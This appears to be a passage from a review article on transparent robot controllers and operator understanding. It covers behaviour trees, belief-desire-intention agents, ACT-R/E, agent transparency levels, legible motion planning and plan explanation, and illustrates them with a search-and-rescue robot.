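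If R5 has been awake for one minute and is crossing open floor with its head scanning, the first condition in each sequence fails, so each sequence fails. The fallback moves on until it reaches Roam, which returns "running". The next tick starts again from the left. If the motors have since become overloaded, the tick reaches the second sequence before Roam, and R5 stops.

The tree does not reproduce R5's plan exactly. The order of its children is fixed, so a time limit has to replace Sleep's rising priority. The time limit is easier to read because the operator doesn't have to track a changing number. However, the rising priority lets R5 fall asleep early when it is only roaming and wait longer when it has something more important to do. The tree would need several sleep branches with different time limits to do the same.

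Behaviour trees are good at hiding detail without changing its meaning. Every subtree returns one of the same three results, whatever it contains. *A Survey of Behavior Trees in Robotics and AI* (Iovino, Scukins and colleagues, 2020) identifies this common interface as the reason that trees are modular. An engineer can replace the "confirm the person" branch without touching the others. *Behavior Trees in Robot Control Systems* (2022) recommends giving each subtree a descriptive name, so that software can collapse it into a labelled box and open it again on request.

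The same work treats the nodes mathematically. Let T₁ and T₂ be two subtrees, and let F₁ and F₂ be the sets of situations in which each one fails. Fallback(T₁, T₂) fails only in F₁ ∩ F₂, the situations that belong to both sets. If T₁ returns the robot through the front door and T₂ through the loading bay, the combination fails only when neither route works. Regrouping makes no difference either:

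Fallback(T₁, Fallback(T₂, T₃)) = Fallback(T₁, T₂, T₃)

An engineer can therefore gather several branches under one heading for the operator's benefit, and the robot will behave exactly as before.

Trees can also run branches at the same time. *A System for Fast, Resilient, and Adaptable Loco-Manipulation Behaviors on Humanoid Robots* (2026) describes a parallel node, which succeeds when at least M of its N children succeed and fails when more than N − M fail. A search robot could use this node to drive and listen for voices at once, but its operator would have two active branches to follow.

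### Agents with beliefs, desires and intentions

The computer scientists Louise Dennis, Michael Fisher and Michael Winikoff have worked on controllers that organise decisions in everyday terms. A belief-desire-intention (BDI) agent is a program with beliefs (information it treats as true), desires (goals it is meant to achieve) and intentions (plans it has adopted). These words label parts of the program and don't imply that the robot has a mind.

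A BDI search robot might have the desire "search every room" and the beliefs "room 12 is unsearched", "its door is open" and "the battery is at 60%". Its library could contain a plan that applies when a room is unsearched, its door is open and the battery is above 30%. The plan is to drive to the door, enter and scan. Since all the conditions hold, the program adopts the plan, and "search room 12" becomes an intention.

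To answer "Why did you enter room 12?", the program looks up the intention and reports the desire and beliefs that led to it. To answer "Why didn't you enter?", it finds the condition that failed. If it reports that the robot believed the door was shut, and the operator can see on the video that the door is open, the operator knows which belief to correct.

Engineers can also test a BDI program by model checking. They state a property, such as "the robot never adopts a plan to enter a room that it believes contains gas". The model checker then works through every sequence of decisions the agent could make, given every combination of incoming beliefs that the engineers have allowed for. If it finds a violation, it returns the steps that led to it. Because the check is exhaustive, it finds every violation within the model, including rare faults that an operator can easily miss when watching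 the robot at twenty doorways.

The work grows quickly with the number of beliefs, because ten yes-or-no beliefs can occur in 1,024 combinations and thirty in about a billion. The guarantee also covers only how the robot acts on its beliefs, so a robot with a broken gas sensor can satisfy the property and still drive into a room full of gas.

Mota and Sridharan (2020), in *Axiom Learning and Belief Tracing for Transparent Decision Making in Robotics*, built a robot arm that answers similar questions by logic, although it is not a BDI agent. When asked why it had picked up a blue block, the robot answered that it had to pick up the orange block underneath. To produce such an answer, the program looks through later actions in the plan for one that a rule would have blocked. In this case, the rule was that the robot can't pick up an object with another on top. The program then checks whether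 the blocking condition held before the action in question and was gone afterwards. For a "why not" question, it looks for a rule that forbids the suggested action. For example, the robot would not put a block on a tennis ball because the ball has an irregular surface.

This robot can also learn new rules from experience. Each learned rule has a strength that decays if the robot doesn't use it or learn it again, and the program deletes rules that become too weak. An operator can still read the current rules, but one who memorised last month's rules may misunderstand how the robot makes decisions.

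### FAMILIAR

In *Improving HRI Through Robot Architecture Transparency* (2021), Hindemith, Wiebel-Herboth and colleagues describe FAMILIAR, a controller they designed specifically for people with no background in computing. They generally favored making it easy to understand over making it more capable when the two goals conflicted.

Person-detection software usually outputs coordinates for boxes drawn on a camera image, which mean little to most people. FAMILIAR converts these coordinates into a "semantic sensor" with a simple value, such as whether a person is visible. Each behaviour lists the sensor values it needs, any behaviours that must finish first, and the action it triggers. Related behaviours form a group called an interaction protocol, which has a priority.

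On the search robot, one protocol might contain "enter the room", "scan" and "report", while another with a higher priority takes the robot back to the entrance when its battery is low. The controller stays with the current protocol unless a behaviour in a higher-priority one becomes possible, and it can return to the first protocol later. Within a protocol, it chooses a behaviour that follows from the one just completed, if there is one. Otherwise it takes whichever the designer listed first.

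The display colours each condition of an active protocol green if it holds and red if it doesn't. This is especially useful when the robot does nothing. If "enter the room" has a green icon for battery and a red one for an open door, the operator can see that the door is stopping the robot. ABOD3 highlights the parts of the plan that are running, so its users have to work out why another part isn't running.

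FAMILIAR never runs two behaviours at once, so users have only one to follow at a time. A search robot that needed to drive and call out to survivors would have to alternate between the two, unless an engineer combined them into a single behaviour. The designers accepted this limitation. Users learned the architecture better when they built behaviours themselves in a simple editor.

Hindemith and colleagues argue that hierarchical controllers, including Bryson's architecture and behaviour trees, are hard for untrained people to follow. Rotsidis and colleagues in the Bath group argue the opposite, that a fixed hierarchy of priorities makes a plan easy to show to non-experts. Hindemith and colleagues cite their own earlier study to show that untrained users can't follow state machines, but they support the claim about hierarchies only by argument. FAMILIAR also has a hierarchy, though a shallow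 one. The dispute may therefore be mostly about how many levels a person can follow, and a trained rescue operator could probably follow more than a first-time user.

### Where readability runs out

Even in a good notation, a large plan is hard to read. R5's microcontroller can hold a plan of up to 255 elements, and the desktop version of Instinct allows 65,535. Any two drives might also interfere with each other, as two did in R5's collisions, and the number of possible pairs rises from 15 with six drives to 780 with forty. An operator could therefore understand every drive in a large plan and still be surprised by what they do together.

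Hiding the lower levels makes the display manageable, but it may also hide the reason for an action. An operator who sees only that Emergency Avoid is active doesn't know why the robot turned left. Theodorou and colleagues want each user to be able to choose the level of detail, which helps if the user knows where to look. In *Making Robot Behaviors Automatically Transparent*, Walker (2025) says that building transparency into a robot's behaviour often takes substantial effort and expertise, and proposes automating the work.

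A readable plan may also depend on perception that nobody can read. On a modern robot, the answer to a behaviour tree condition such as "possible person nearby?" usually comes from a trained network. If that network responds to orange vests instead of people, the log will accurately show that the answer was no and that the robot therefore left the room, but it won't show the mistake behind the decision.

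A part's name can mislead the operator. R5's Detect Human drive responds to heat, and Wortham and colleagues acknowledge that an animal could set it off and that the method is not particularly accurate. The name "Approach Something Warm" would give the operator a better idea of what to expect. The operator also needs to see the evidence behind each condition, such as the heat reading or the part of the camera image that the network labelled as a person.

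### Readable plans over learned skills

Hand-written plans have become less common, mostly because learned controllers can do things that nobody knows how to write down. One response is to combine the two, so that a readable plan chooses what the robot does next and learned skills carry out the steps. In a behaviour tree, for example, "open the door" could be a learned policy that returns success, failure or running like any other action.

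Operators of hierarchical vision-language-action models can read each written subtask, but not the process that chose it. A behaviour tree lets them read that process too.

Engineers increasingly use language models to write behavior trees. Early systems often filled in fixed templates, whereas later ones write complete trees from a description of the task, sometimes using models with fewer than 7 billion parameters. *Interpretable Robot Control via Structured Behavior Trees and Large Language Models* (2025) aims to make robot control interpretable by combining behavior trees with language models. *Contract-Grounded Behavior Tree Synthesis via Coding Agents* (2026) uses coding agents to write the trees, while *Design and Evaluation of an Assisted Programming Interface for Behavior Trees* (2026) presents an interface that helps a person write them.

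A model can write a readable controller even if the model itself is unreadable. If it finishes writing the tree before the search begins, it has no further part in choosing actions. The operator can inspect the tree, change it and watch it run, just as if a person had written it, and an engineer can test it before anyone relies on it. These advantages shrink if the model keeps rewriting the tree during the search, because the operator would have to read each new version while supervising the robot.

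Many earlier systems gave the language model a list of objects in the scene, which separate perception software had prepared. Newer systems leave more to the model, and *Learning Structured Robot Policies from Vision-Language Models via Synthetic Neuro-Symbolic Supervision* (2026) generates the tree directly from images. Engineers then don't have to build and maintain a separate perception step, but operators lose a list they could have checked for obvious mistakes, such as a cabinet labelled "wall".

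In *Declarative Reactive Robot Behaviors from Imperative Language Models* (2026), the language model writes both the tree and the Python code for the nodes at the ends of its branches. This allows more open-ended behaviour than a fixed library of actions. Operators can in principle read the code, but few will do so during a rescue, so most will rely on the node names. An engineer should therefore confirm that each node does what its name says, for example that "check for survivors" does more than detect heat.

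Learned skills make the results harder to trust as well. A hand-written turn is complete when the robot has rotated by the right angle, but a learned skill for opening doors may need another network to judge whether the door is open. If that network wrongly judges that the door is open, the sequence moves on and the robot drives into the door, and the display shows two successful steps before the collision.

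This kind of controller would still help an operator work out why a search robot turned back at a doorway. The active branch would show whether the robot's battery was low or it had mistaken a shiny floor for a drop. But if a learned skill for entering rooms failed because the doorway was unusually dark, the display would show only "enter room: failed", and the operator would not know which other doorways were likely to cause the same failure.

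## Controllers modelled on the human mind

Wortham and colleagues wanted robots to display their plans because people evolved to understand other people, not machines. Researchers at the US Naval Research Laboratory started from a similar idea but wanted to make the robot think more like a person, so that its operator would have less to learn.

In *Cognitive Tools for Humanoid Robots in Space*, Sofge, Perzanowski and colleagues (2004) hypothesised that people will find a robot easier to predict and understand the more it behaves like a human being. They also hypothesised that people and robots will communicate more easily if they represent things in some of the same ways. Many robots store positions and movements as matrices of numbers, whereas people think in terms such as "left of the table". A robot that reasons in matrices has to translate for its operator, who sees only the translation.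 If the robot instead reasons in terms such as "left of the table", the operator can follow the reasoning itself.

Schultz (2007), in *Using Computational Cognitive Models to Improve Human-Robot Interaction*, also expected that operators who understand a robot's decisions could recognise and repair its mistakes more quickly. Neither paper tested these predictions on operators.

### Taking the operator's viewpoint

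The laboratory concentrated on perspective-taking, or working out what another person can see from where they are. Trafton, Cassimatis and colleagues (2005), in *Enabling effective human-robot interaction using perspective-taking in robots*, studied how astronauts do this when they work together. According to Schultz, the group analysed about 4,000 utterances from two astronauts and a ground controller during training for a space station assembly task. The astronauts changed their frame of reference in roughly every other utterance. One sentence from the ground controller contained five changes, with phrases such as "under the rail" and "by your right hand". About a quarter of the time, the astronauts had to adopt someone else's viewpoint or get the other person to adopt theirs.

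Schultz describes an astronaut who asks a robot to "pass me the wrench" when the robot's camera shows two wrenches and something hides one of them from the astronaut. A human helper would probably pass the one the astronaut can see. The laboratory built two models that solve such problems. One uses Polyscheme, which can simulate the scene from the astronaut's position and apply its usual reasoning to that view. Only one wrench appears in the view, so the request is no longer ambiguous. The 2005 system ran on a working robot and solved a series of these problems.

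People seem to like and benefit from a robot's ability to take their perspective. In the two studies reported in *Perspective-Taking With Robots* (2005), people who gave a robot an ambiguous request preferred it either to ask what they meant or to take their perspective. In the user study in *The impact of adding perspective-taking to spatial referencing during human–robot interaction*, people found objects faster when a robot described the objects' positions from the person's viewpoint.

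However, a robot doesn't have to think like a person to do this. A conventional program could draw a straight line from the astronaut's eyes to each wrench, check whether anything blocks it, and pass the same wrench. These studies are therefore good evidence for taking into account what the operator can see, but not for modelling the controller on the human mind.

### How ACT-R/E chooses an action

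The laboratory's most complete attempt at a human-like controller is ACT-R/E, which Trafton, Hiatt and colleagues (2013) describe in detail. It adapts ACT-R, a program psychologists use to simulate human thinking, for use in a robot. Its psychological terms, like those of belief-desire-intention agents, name parts of a program.

ACT-R/E holds facts in one memory and rules in another. A few buffers hold what the controller is working with, such as the current goal, the object it is attending to and the last fact it recalled. Each rule has a condition and a result. The controller compares the conditions with the contents of the buffers, picks the rule that matches best and carries out its result, which may be a movement or a change to the buffers. It then repeats the process with the new contents.

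Each fact has an activation, A, which determines whether and how quickly the controller can recall it. In simplified form:

A = B + C + ε

B is higher for facts that the controller has used often or recently, C is higher for facts related to the current situation, and ε is a small random number. ACT-R/E includes the random term because human memory is unreliable. Activation represents the log-odds that the controller will need the fact, so a fact with an activation of 1 has odds of about 2.7 to 1, or a 73% chance, of being needed. If several facts fit a request, the controller recalls the most active one. If all their activations are very low, it recalls nothing.

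Rules compete in a similar way. Each has an expected utility, which the controller learns from rewards and which also includes some noise.

Suppose the search robot ran on ACT-R/E and its operator, who can see only the live camera image, typed "check behind the cabinet". There is a cabinet in the image, but the robot also passed one by the stairs a minute ago. With suitable rules, the controller could work through the request like this:

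| Contents of the buffers | Rule that fires | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Goal: check behind "the cabinet" | If the goal names an object not yet identified, recall one with that name | Recalls the cabinet by the stairs |
| Candidate: cabinet by the stairs | If there is a candidate, check whether the operator can see it | It is not in the camera image |
| Candidate is out of the operator's view | If the operator can't see the candidate, recall another | Recalls the cabinet by the window |
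| Candidate: cabinet by the window | If there is a candidate, check whether the operator can see it | It is in the camera image |
| Candidate is in the operator's view | If the operator can see the candidate, go to it | Drives behind the cabinet by the window |

Without the rules about the operator's view, the robot would leave the room and drive back to the stairs, which would puzzle the operator.

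A planner could choose the right cabinet by ignoring every cabinet outside the image. The two controllers would differ more in their mistakes. ACT-R/E might confuse two similar cabinets it had passed at about the same time, as a person might, and an operator could probably guess what had happened. A planner's mistakes would be more likely to come from something like a coordinate error, which has no obvious human equivalent. The case for a human-like controller is therefore strongest when the robot makes mistakes.

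ACT-R/E also makes some mistakes by chance. If two cabinets have activations of 1.2 and 1.0 before noise, the controller will usually recall the first. But if the noise adds 0.1 to the first and 0.4 to the second, it will recall the second. An operator who understood every rule could still be unable to predict which cabinet the robot would choose that time.

The noise lets the controller try rules it would not otherwise choose. Trafton and colleagues used ACT-R/E to simulate how babies learn to follow another person's gaze. At first, the model was strongly biased towards looking at random objects. Noise occasionally made it follow the adult's gaze instead. This earned rewards more often, so the model gradually came to select that rule most of the time. The simulation closely matched data from babies aged 6 to 11 months. An engineer who removed the noise to make a robot more predictable might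 also stop it from learning in this way.

### What the laboratory tested

ACT-R/E has performed well in tests with people, but mostly at helping the robot understand the person. In one scenario, a robot and a human have orders to patrol the south area next, then receive new orders to go west. The human heads south anyway. The robot simulates what the human would do under different beliefs, infers that they have forgotten the change, and reminds them.

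Thirty-five people watched videos of the ACT-R/E robot and two others, one that pointed out every departure from what it expected and one that only followed the human. Viewers rated the ACT-R/E robot the most natural and the most intelligent. Its average intelligence rating on a seven-point scale was 6.24, compared with 5.00 for the robot that pointed out departures and 2.81 for the follower. Trafton and colleagues did not ask viewers to predict what any of the robots would do next, so a robot that seemed intelligent may still have been hard to anticipate.

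In another experiment, people told a memorised story to a robot and had to resume it after an interruption. For 11 of the 22 participants, the robot used a model of human forgetting to decide whether to remind them where they had stopped. It helped everyone who seemed to need it and rarely gave reminders to those who didn't. The participants who received help rated the robot as more natural and useful.

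Trafton and colleagues suggest that a robot with these abilities could find victims in a burning building by working out where people would go to escape the smoke. But the robot's operator might still not know why it had turned back at a doorway.

The laboratory came closer to testing whether people could predict a robot's behaviour when it taught one to play hide and seek. The robot learned which hiding places worked, much as a three-and-a-half-year-old girl had. About 60 visitors played or watched, but there was no formal evaluation. The researchers counted a game as a success if the visitor had to look in more than one place, which meant the visitor had failed to predict where the robot would hide.

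### Yufik's situation models

The cognitive scientist Yan Yufik makes a more ambitious proposal, in which the robot builds a model of the situation that operators can compare with their own. In *Situational Understanding in the Human and the Machine*, Yufik and Malhotra (2021) argue that people understand a situation by identifying its objects, how each behaves and how they relate to one another. They want the machine to compute the same three things, accept a task in the operator's terms, work out what to do in an unfamiliar situation, and explain its decision.

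The patent *Method and systems for enhancing collaboration between robots and human operators* (Yufik and Yufik, 2021) proposes a robot controller modelled on the human mind, with a pool of artificial neurons that respond to sensor data. Neurons that the controller repeatedly selects together become linked. The controller divides the resulting network into tightly connected groups, called packets, each of which represents an object. Switching between packets carries a penalty, so the controller tries different selections within one packet before moving to another.

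An arrow, or vector, can summarise the activity in a packet, and it turns as the object's behaviour changes. If the arrows for two objects move in a coordinated way, the controller registers a relation between the objects. It can then run the model forwards to predict what will happen, or backwards to infer what probably happened before.

In one of the patent's examples, a robot controls a city's traffic lights. It detects an ambulance with its siren on and an accident elsewhere, registers the relation "rescues" between them, and turns the lights green along the ambulance's route. If the siren were off, the robot would not register that relation. The driver can see the robot's plan on a display and tell it that the ambulance will turn off the route earlier than planned. The robot then changes the lights to match.

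The search robot's operator could make a similar correction. If the display showed "wall closes off room 14" but the operator saw a toppled cabinet in the video, they could change this to "cabinet blocks door". The robot could then look for a way around the cabinet.

Yufik and Malhotra apply the idea to the 1987 attack on the USS Stark, an American frigate. An Iraqi fighter hit the ship with two missiles, killing 37 people. A surveillance aircraft had identified the fighter as friendly, which Yufik and Malhotra say led the crew to disregard its hostile manoeuvres. They suggest that a machine with a situation model could have warned the captain that the fighter was probably an enemy. If the captain had asked why, the machine could have answered that the fighter had turned sharply and was descending and accelerating towards the ship.

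Nobody has shown that such a machine would have helped. The Stark and ambulance cases are thought experiments, and so is the patent's example of the Three Mile Island nuclear accident. The only working system that Yufik and Malhotra report is a simple proof of concept for recognising targets. Dividing its network into packets made the problem almost 100 times less complex, with an acceptably small error. This may make the method practical to run, but it doesn't show that operators would understand the result. Yufik and Malhotra treat measuring any improvement in performance as outside the scope of their paper.

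They also call the machine's processes "isomorphic" with the operator's, meaning that the parts of one correspond to the parts of the other. This claim depends on Yufik's theory of how the brain works. Even if the theory is wrong, a display of objects and relations might still help operators, but other controllers could provide one too. The names of the relations also need checking, as the name of R5's Detect Human drive does, because a movement pattern labelled "threatens" might also fit an aircraft avoiding a storm.

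### Objections to human-like processing

A robot that seems human in one respect may lead people to expect other human abilities. If the search robot reports "a cabinet on your left", its operator may assume that it also knows when a cabinet is about to fall, or that a child might hide inside one. The controller may have only a label and a position. An operator who thinks of the robot as a machine might be more likely to check.

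The laboratory's researchers could reply that they never tried to make robots look human. *Communicating and Collaborating with Robotic Agents* (2009), a book chapter about their work, describes the goal as robots that think and act like a person "rather than look like a person". A tracked robot with no face could reason about space as people do. A human-shaped robot's appearance is misleading if the robot runs on a learned network that works nothing like a mind.

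This reply deals with appearance, but speech and behaviour can also raise false expectations. A robot may work out someone's viewpoint in a human-like way yet lack a human's knowledge of fire or falling furniture. Engineers would still need to tell the operator how the robot differs from a person.

Human-like processing also wastes some of a robot's advantages. The search robot's distance sensor can measure a whole room precisely, whereas people judge distances roughly and, according to Trafton and colleagues, systematically underestimate their distance from landmarks. ACT-R/E reproduces errors of this kind. Trafton and colleagues accept that its spatial reasoning is less accurate than standard robot mapping, and that ACT-R/E is the wrong tool when a task needs fast, numerically accurate answers. Human-like forgetting would also hinder a search.

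Some of the robot's senses have no human counterpart. ACT-R/E leaves the interpretation of raw sensor data to other software, which would have to turn a heat reading into something like "warm object" before the rules could use it. The operator could follow the reasoning only from that point on, as with a readable plan.

One compromise is to make only the high-level choices human-like. In the hide-and-seek robot, an ACT-R model decided where to hide or look, while a conventional system handled the driving. This loses less accuracy than making the whole controller human-like, and it covers the choices operators most need to understand, since they want to know why the robot chose a room rather than how it steered there.

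It is also hard to show that a controller works as people do. Trafton and colleagues point out that ACT-R/E, like any general programming language, can be made to produce any behaviour that a computer can. Using it therefore doesn't make a robot human-like, so researchers have to compare each model with human data. Because people have only partial insight into their own choices, an operator might not recognise even an accurate copy of human decision-making.

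### Comparing likeness with plain machine logic

To test whether a controller's likeness to the human mind helps operators, researchers could give the same search robot a human-like controller and a conventional planner. They would adjust the two until the robot found volunteers equally often with each, since operators might otherwise do better with one simply because it made fewer mistakes. The operators would then predict the robot's choices, explain its errors and try to correct them.

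The display's wording would also need to vary. Half the operators of each controller would see everyday phrases such as "left of the table", and the other half would see coordinates and route costs. Every message would have to reflect how the controller actually made its decision. If everyday phrases helped equally with both controllers, engineers could keep the planner and improve its display. Human-like processing would be justified only if it gave operators a benefit beyond that of the wording.

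The test should include situations in which comparing the robot to a person would mislead the operator, such as a room where the heat sensor detects something no person could see. It should also run for several weeks, because a human-like controller might help beginners most, and trained operators might learn the planner's logic well enough to do just as well with it.

Nobody appears to have made this comparison. A related study from Matthias Scheutz's laboratory at Tufts University tested a framework that lets team members share knowledge about their task. The framework improved task performance and team efficiency but did not seem to reduce people's workload or improve other subjective measures. The result supports sharing knowledge between people and robots, but a planner can share its map and goals without processing them as a person would.

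## Robots that show or explain what they are doing

Most operators receive a robot whose controller someone else built. The controller may work well, and rebuilding a learned one from readable parts would probably lose some of its abilities. Many researchers therefore leave the controller unchanged and give the robot a way to communicate, such as a screen, a voice or movements that show more clearly what it is doing.

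### The case for a separate layer

Walker argues for separating the design of a robot's behaviour from making that behaviour understandable. At present, artists, interaction designers and engineers have to build communication into everything the robot does, and what they learn from one robot rarely transfers exactly to the next. A separate communication layer could serve many behaviours, and an engineer could reword the search robot's messages without changing the code that steers it.

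Walker tried to make robots easier to understand for the people who review their failures. Software condensed long recordings from two robots, a wheeled machine with an arm and an industrial picking station, into short summaries. Walker did not change how the robots behaved. User studies suggested that the summaries helped people find and diagnose problems.

Walker warns that poor communication can be worse than none, because a robot that floods people with status information or badly timed alerts is a hazard. For example, a search robot's operator has to watch the video for survivors, and a pop-up about the battery could cover one. Designers therefore need a way to decide what the operator should see.

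### Three levels of information

*Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency* (Chen, Procci and colleagues, 2014), from the US Army Research Laboratory, proposed a scheme for sorting the information a robot can give its operator. The scheme is based on the engineer Mica Endsley's three levels of awareness of a changing situation: noticing its elements, understanding what they mean together, and projecting what will happen next.

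| Level | What the operator learns | Sample message from the search robot |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The robot's current state, its goal and the action it intends | "Driving to room 14 to search it. Battery 60%." |
| 2 | The reasoning behind the action, and the constraints on it | "Taking the loading bay. The corridor is shorter, but rubble blocks it." |
| 3 | The predicted outcome, with its uncertainty | "Arriving in 3 to 5 minutes. The battery lasted on 9 of 10 similar trips." |

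*Being Transparent about Transparency* (Lyons, 2013) gives examples of how each kind of information helps. In one, a search-and-rescue robot hovers over one spot for a long time. If the operator knows it is checking a victim for signs of life, the delay makes sense. If it is supposed to be returning to base, something has probably gone wrong. Level 1 information is enough to tell these cases apart.

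In another of Lyons's examples, a robot locates emergency zones by combining satellite images with readings from ground sensors. An operator who has this level 2 information can take over the navigation after hearing that someone has tampered with the ground sensors. A level 3 warning that the robot detects signs of life less reliably in mountains would let the operator send a human search party instead.

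Endsley's levels build on one another, but Chen and colleagues don't think an operator always needs all three. An operator with seconds to decide may need only the proposed action and its likely result. Extra information also takes time to read, so it adds to their workload.

Chen and colleagues judge a display by whether operators accept the robot's correct suggestions and override its wrong ones. They do not expect more information to make operators trust the robot more. If the robot is unreliable, a good display should lower their trust.

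Uncertainty is the hardest thing to display. A rise in the chance of success from 0.95 to 0.99 looks small, but it looks much larger when written as odds, from 19:1 to 99:1. People also take more risks when thinking about losses than about gains. Chen and colleagues found mixed evidence on how to deal with this, but they suggest showing ranges instead of single probabilities, and pictures instead of numbers. In one air traffic control study they review, colours and symbols for uncertainty helped people, but adding the aircraft's projected path did not significantly improve their accuracy.

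Later work, such as *Situation Awareness-Based Agent Transparency And Human-Autonomy Teaming Effectiveness*, extended the scheme to information passing both ways between person and machine. Several teams have tested whether operators perform better with more levels. Users may not even notice the difference. In *A transparency-based action model implemented in a robotic physical trainer*, Aharony, Krakovski and Edan (2023) gave 51 students an exercise coach based partly on the three levels, and the students could not reliably tell its three versions apart.

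The scheme specifies what to show but not where the information comes from. R5, the small search robot from Bath, can supply level 1 and much of level 2, because its log records the active drive and the conditions that released it. R5 makes no predictions, so a level 3 message would have to come from separate software. A learned policy that turns images directly into movements may have no stated reasons. A designer who fills these gaps with a second program must ensure that the program's messages match what the controller does.

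### Legible motion

A robot can also show what it is about to do by the way it moves. In *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning*, Dragan and Srinivasa (2014) distinguish predictable motion from legible motion. Motion is predictable if it matches what people expect once they know the robot's goal. It is legible if people who don't know the goal can infer it quickly and confidently. They compare this to handwriting. People are expected to scrawl in their diaries, but they write more carefully when someone else has to read it.

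A robot can move the way people expect and still not make its goal clear. If it reaches for one of two cups that stand close together, most people would expect its hand to go straight there. But straight paths to the two cups look much alike at first, so an observer may not be able to tell early on which cup the robot is reaching for.

To choose a more legible path, the robot needs a model of how an observer guesses its goal. Dragan and Srinivasa assume that people expect efficient movement, so they favour whichever goal the movement so far would serve efficiently. With the terms that are the same for every goal left out, their formula is:

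P(G | path from S to Q) ∝ exp(V_G(S) − V_G(Q)) × P(G)

S is the starting point and Q is the hand's current position. V_G(S) and V_G(Q) are the lowest costs of reaching goal G from those two points, and P(G) is how likely the goal seemed before the hand moved. ∝ means "in proportion to", so the results for all the goals have to be scaled to add up to 1. A goal becomes more probable the more the movement has reduced the remaining cost of reaching it.

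Suppose the robot's hand starts 50 cm from each of two cups, which stand 28 cm apart, and the robot wants the right-hand one. Each 10 cm of travel costs 1, and both cups seem equally likely at first. Halfway along the straight path, the hand is 25 cm from the right cup and 31.9 cm from the left one. The remaining cost has fallen from 5 to 2.5 for the right cup, and from 5 to 3.19 for the left. Those are falls of 2.5 and 1.81, so:

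P(right) = e^2.5 / (e^2.5 + e^1.81) ≈ 0.67

Now suppose the hand swings out to the right first and turns towards the cup halfway through the movement. At the turn it is again 25 cm from the right cup, but it is 42.4 cm from the left one. The remaining cost for the left cup has fallen by only 0.76, so:

P(right) = e^2.5 / (e^2.5 + e^0.76) ≈ 0.85

The swing helps most in the first half of the movement, when an early guess is most useful.

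| Share of the movement completed | P(right), straight path | P(right), path that swings right |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| A quarter | 0.56 | 0.68 |
| Half | 0.67 | 0.85 |
| Three quarters | 0.81 | 0.89 |

A path's legibility score is the average probability of the true goal, G*, over the whole movement:

legibility = ∫ P(G* | path up to time t) f(t) dt / ∫ f(t) dt

The weight f(t), which could be the time remaining, for example, is larger early in the movement. If we use only the last three rows of the table, with weights of 3, 2 and 1, the straight path scores 0.64 and the swinging path 0.77. The robot starts from the most efficient path and keeps adjusting it to raise the score. In this example, the clearer path is about 57 cm long instead of 50 cm.

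A robot can exaggerate its motion too much. With two cups, the legibility score keeps rising as the hand swings further out, but a real person would start to think that the robot had broken down or had a different goal. Dragan and Srinivasa (2013), in *Generating Legible Motion*, therefore limited how inefficient the path could be. They report that people inferred the goal more easily within that limit, but beyond it became significantly less confident that they knew the robot's intent.

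For the 2014 paper, Dragan and Srinivasa recruited 432 people online to watch videos of a moving dot, a two-armed robot called HERB or a human reaching for one of two objects. Some stopped the video as soon as they thought they knew the target, and scored more for an early correct guess. They averaged 6.75 with the exaggerated movements and 5.73 with the direct ones. Random guessing would have scored about 2.5, so the direct movements were already fairly clear.

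The others rated how well each movement matched what they had expected. The direct path matched better for the dot and the human, but not for HERB. When Dragan and Srinivasa asked five more people how HERB would reach for the object, all five imagined different paths for different reasons. One thought HERB's hand was so big that it would knock over the other object. The formula depends on what the observer considers efficient, and people seem to disagree about this when the robot is unfamiliar.

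A search robot could use the same method in a corridor, by moving left early to show that it will take the left-hand door. This would help the operator predict its next move, but it would not explain why the robot chose that door. It could also take the robot closer to an obstacle than people would expect, as the legible path did in one of Dragan and Srinivasa's simulations. Near unstable rubble, that risk would outweigh the benefit of making the robot easier to predict.

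### Summaries of a controller's behaviour

Legible motion concerns one movement at a time, but Bradley Hayes and Julie Shah wanted operators to be able to ask about a controller's behaviour in general. Their 2017 paper, *Improving Robot Controller Transparency Through Autonomous Policy Explanation*, describes software that monitors a running controller and answers questions about when the robot does something, what it does in a given situation, and why it did not do something else.

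An engineer first writes a list of yes-or-no tests with a phrase for each, such as "the floor is shiny" or "the battery is low". While the robot works, the software records each situation and the action the robot takes. If the operator asks "When do you turn back?", the software collects every situation in which the robot turned back and describes each one using the tests. It then looks for the shortest logical expression that is true of those situations and no others, using a method developed to simplify electronic circuits.

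Suppose the search robot has three tests: shiny floor, low battery and dark room. These can combine in eight ways, and the robot turns back in six of them. A list of all six would be tedious to read. If the two exceptions are those with neither a shiny floor nor a low battery, the software can instead answer, "I turn back when the floor is shiny or the battery is low."

To explain why the robot did not enter a room, the software finds similar situations in which the robot would have entered and reports how they differ from the actual one. The answer might be "I enter when the floor is not shiny." An operator could then check the floor.

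Hayes and Shah showed that the method works with both hand-written programs and learned policies, because it needs only a record of situations and actions. This is a large practical advantage, but it also means that the summary describes a pattern in the robot's behaviour, which may differ from the cause. If every shiny floor in the recordings was in a dark room, the software can't determine whether the policy responds to the shine or the darkness. If the policy responds to a door frame because it resembles something in the training recordings, the summary can't mention this unless an engineer has written a test for it. The operator may therefore predict the robot's behaviour well in familiar buildings but wrongly in a new one.

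### Explaining only the difference

Even a correct explanation can fail if it doesn't address what the operator has misunderstood. In *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2017) complain that planning software usually justifies its plans in terms of its own model of the task, a practice they compare to a soliloquy. In their view, a plan puzzles people when another plan looks better under the people's own model, so the robot should report only the relevant differences between the two models.

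Their example is Fetch, a wheeled robot with one arm. It has to tuck in its arm and lower its torso before it moves, or it may topple over. Its task is to carry a block across a room, so it plans to pick up the block, tuck its arm, move, and put the block down. A person who doesn't know about the danger would leave out the tucking. The person's model lacks three facts:

1. Moving requires a tucked arm.
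2. Moving requires a lowered torso.
3. Tucking the arm also lowers the torso.

Fetch needs to report only that moving requires a tucked arm. People can then work out the rest of the plan themselves.

Let π* be the robot's plan, which is the cheapest plan in its own model. An explanation is a set of facts that changes the person's model into a new one, M̂. It is complete if:

cost of π* in M̂ = lowest cost of any plan in M̂

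The software searches for the smallest complete explanation. It starts with the person's model and tries corrections from the robot's model, one fact at a time, until the robot's plan is the best one available in the corrected model.

The smallest explanation may stop working when the person learns more about the robot. If the person learns the first fact from Fetch and later reads the second in a manual, but doesn't know the third, Fetch's plan now seems to be missing a step, lowering the torso. Chakraborti and colleagues call an explanation monotonic if no further facts about the robot's model can invalidate it. In this example, a monotonic explanation needs two of the three facts, so designers have to choose between a shorter explanation and one that remains valid.

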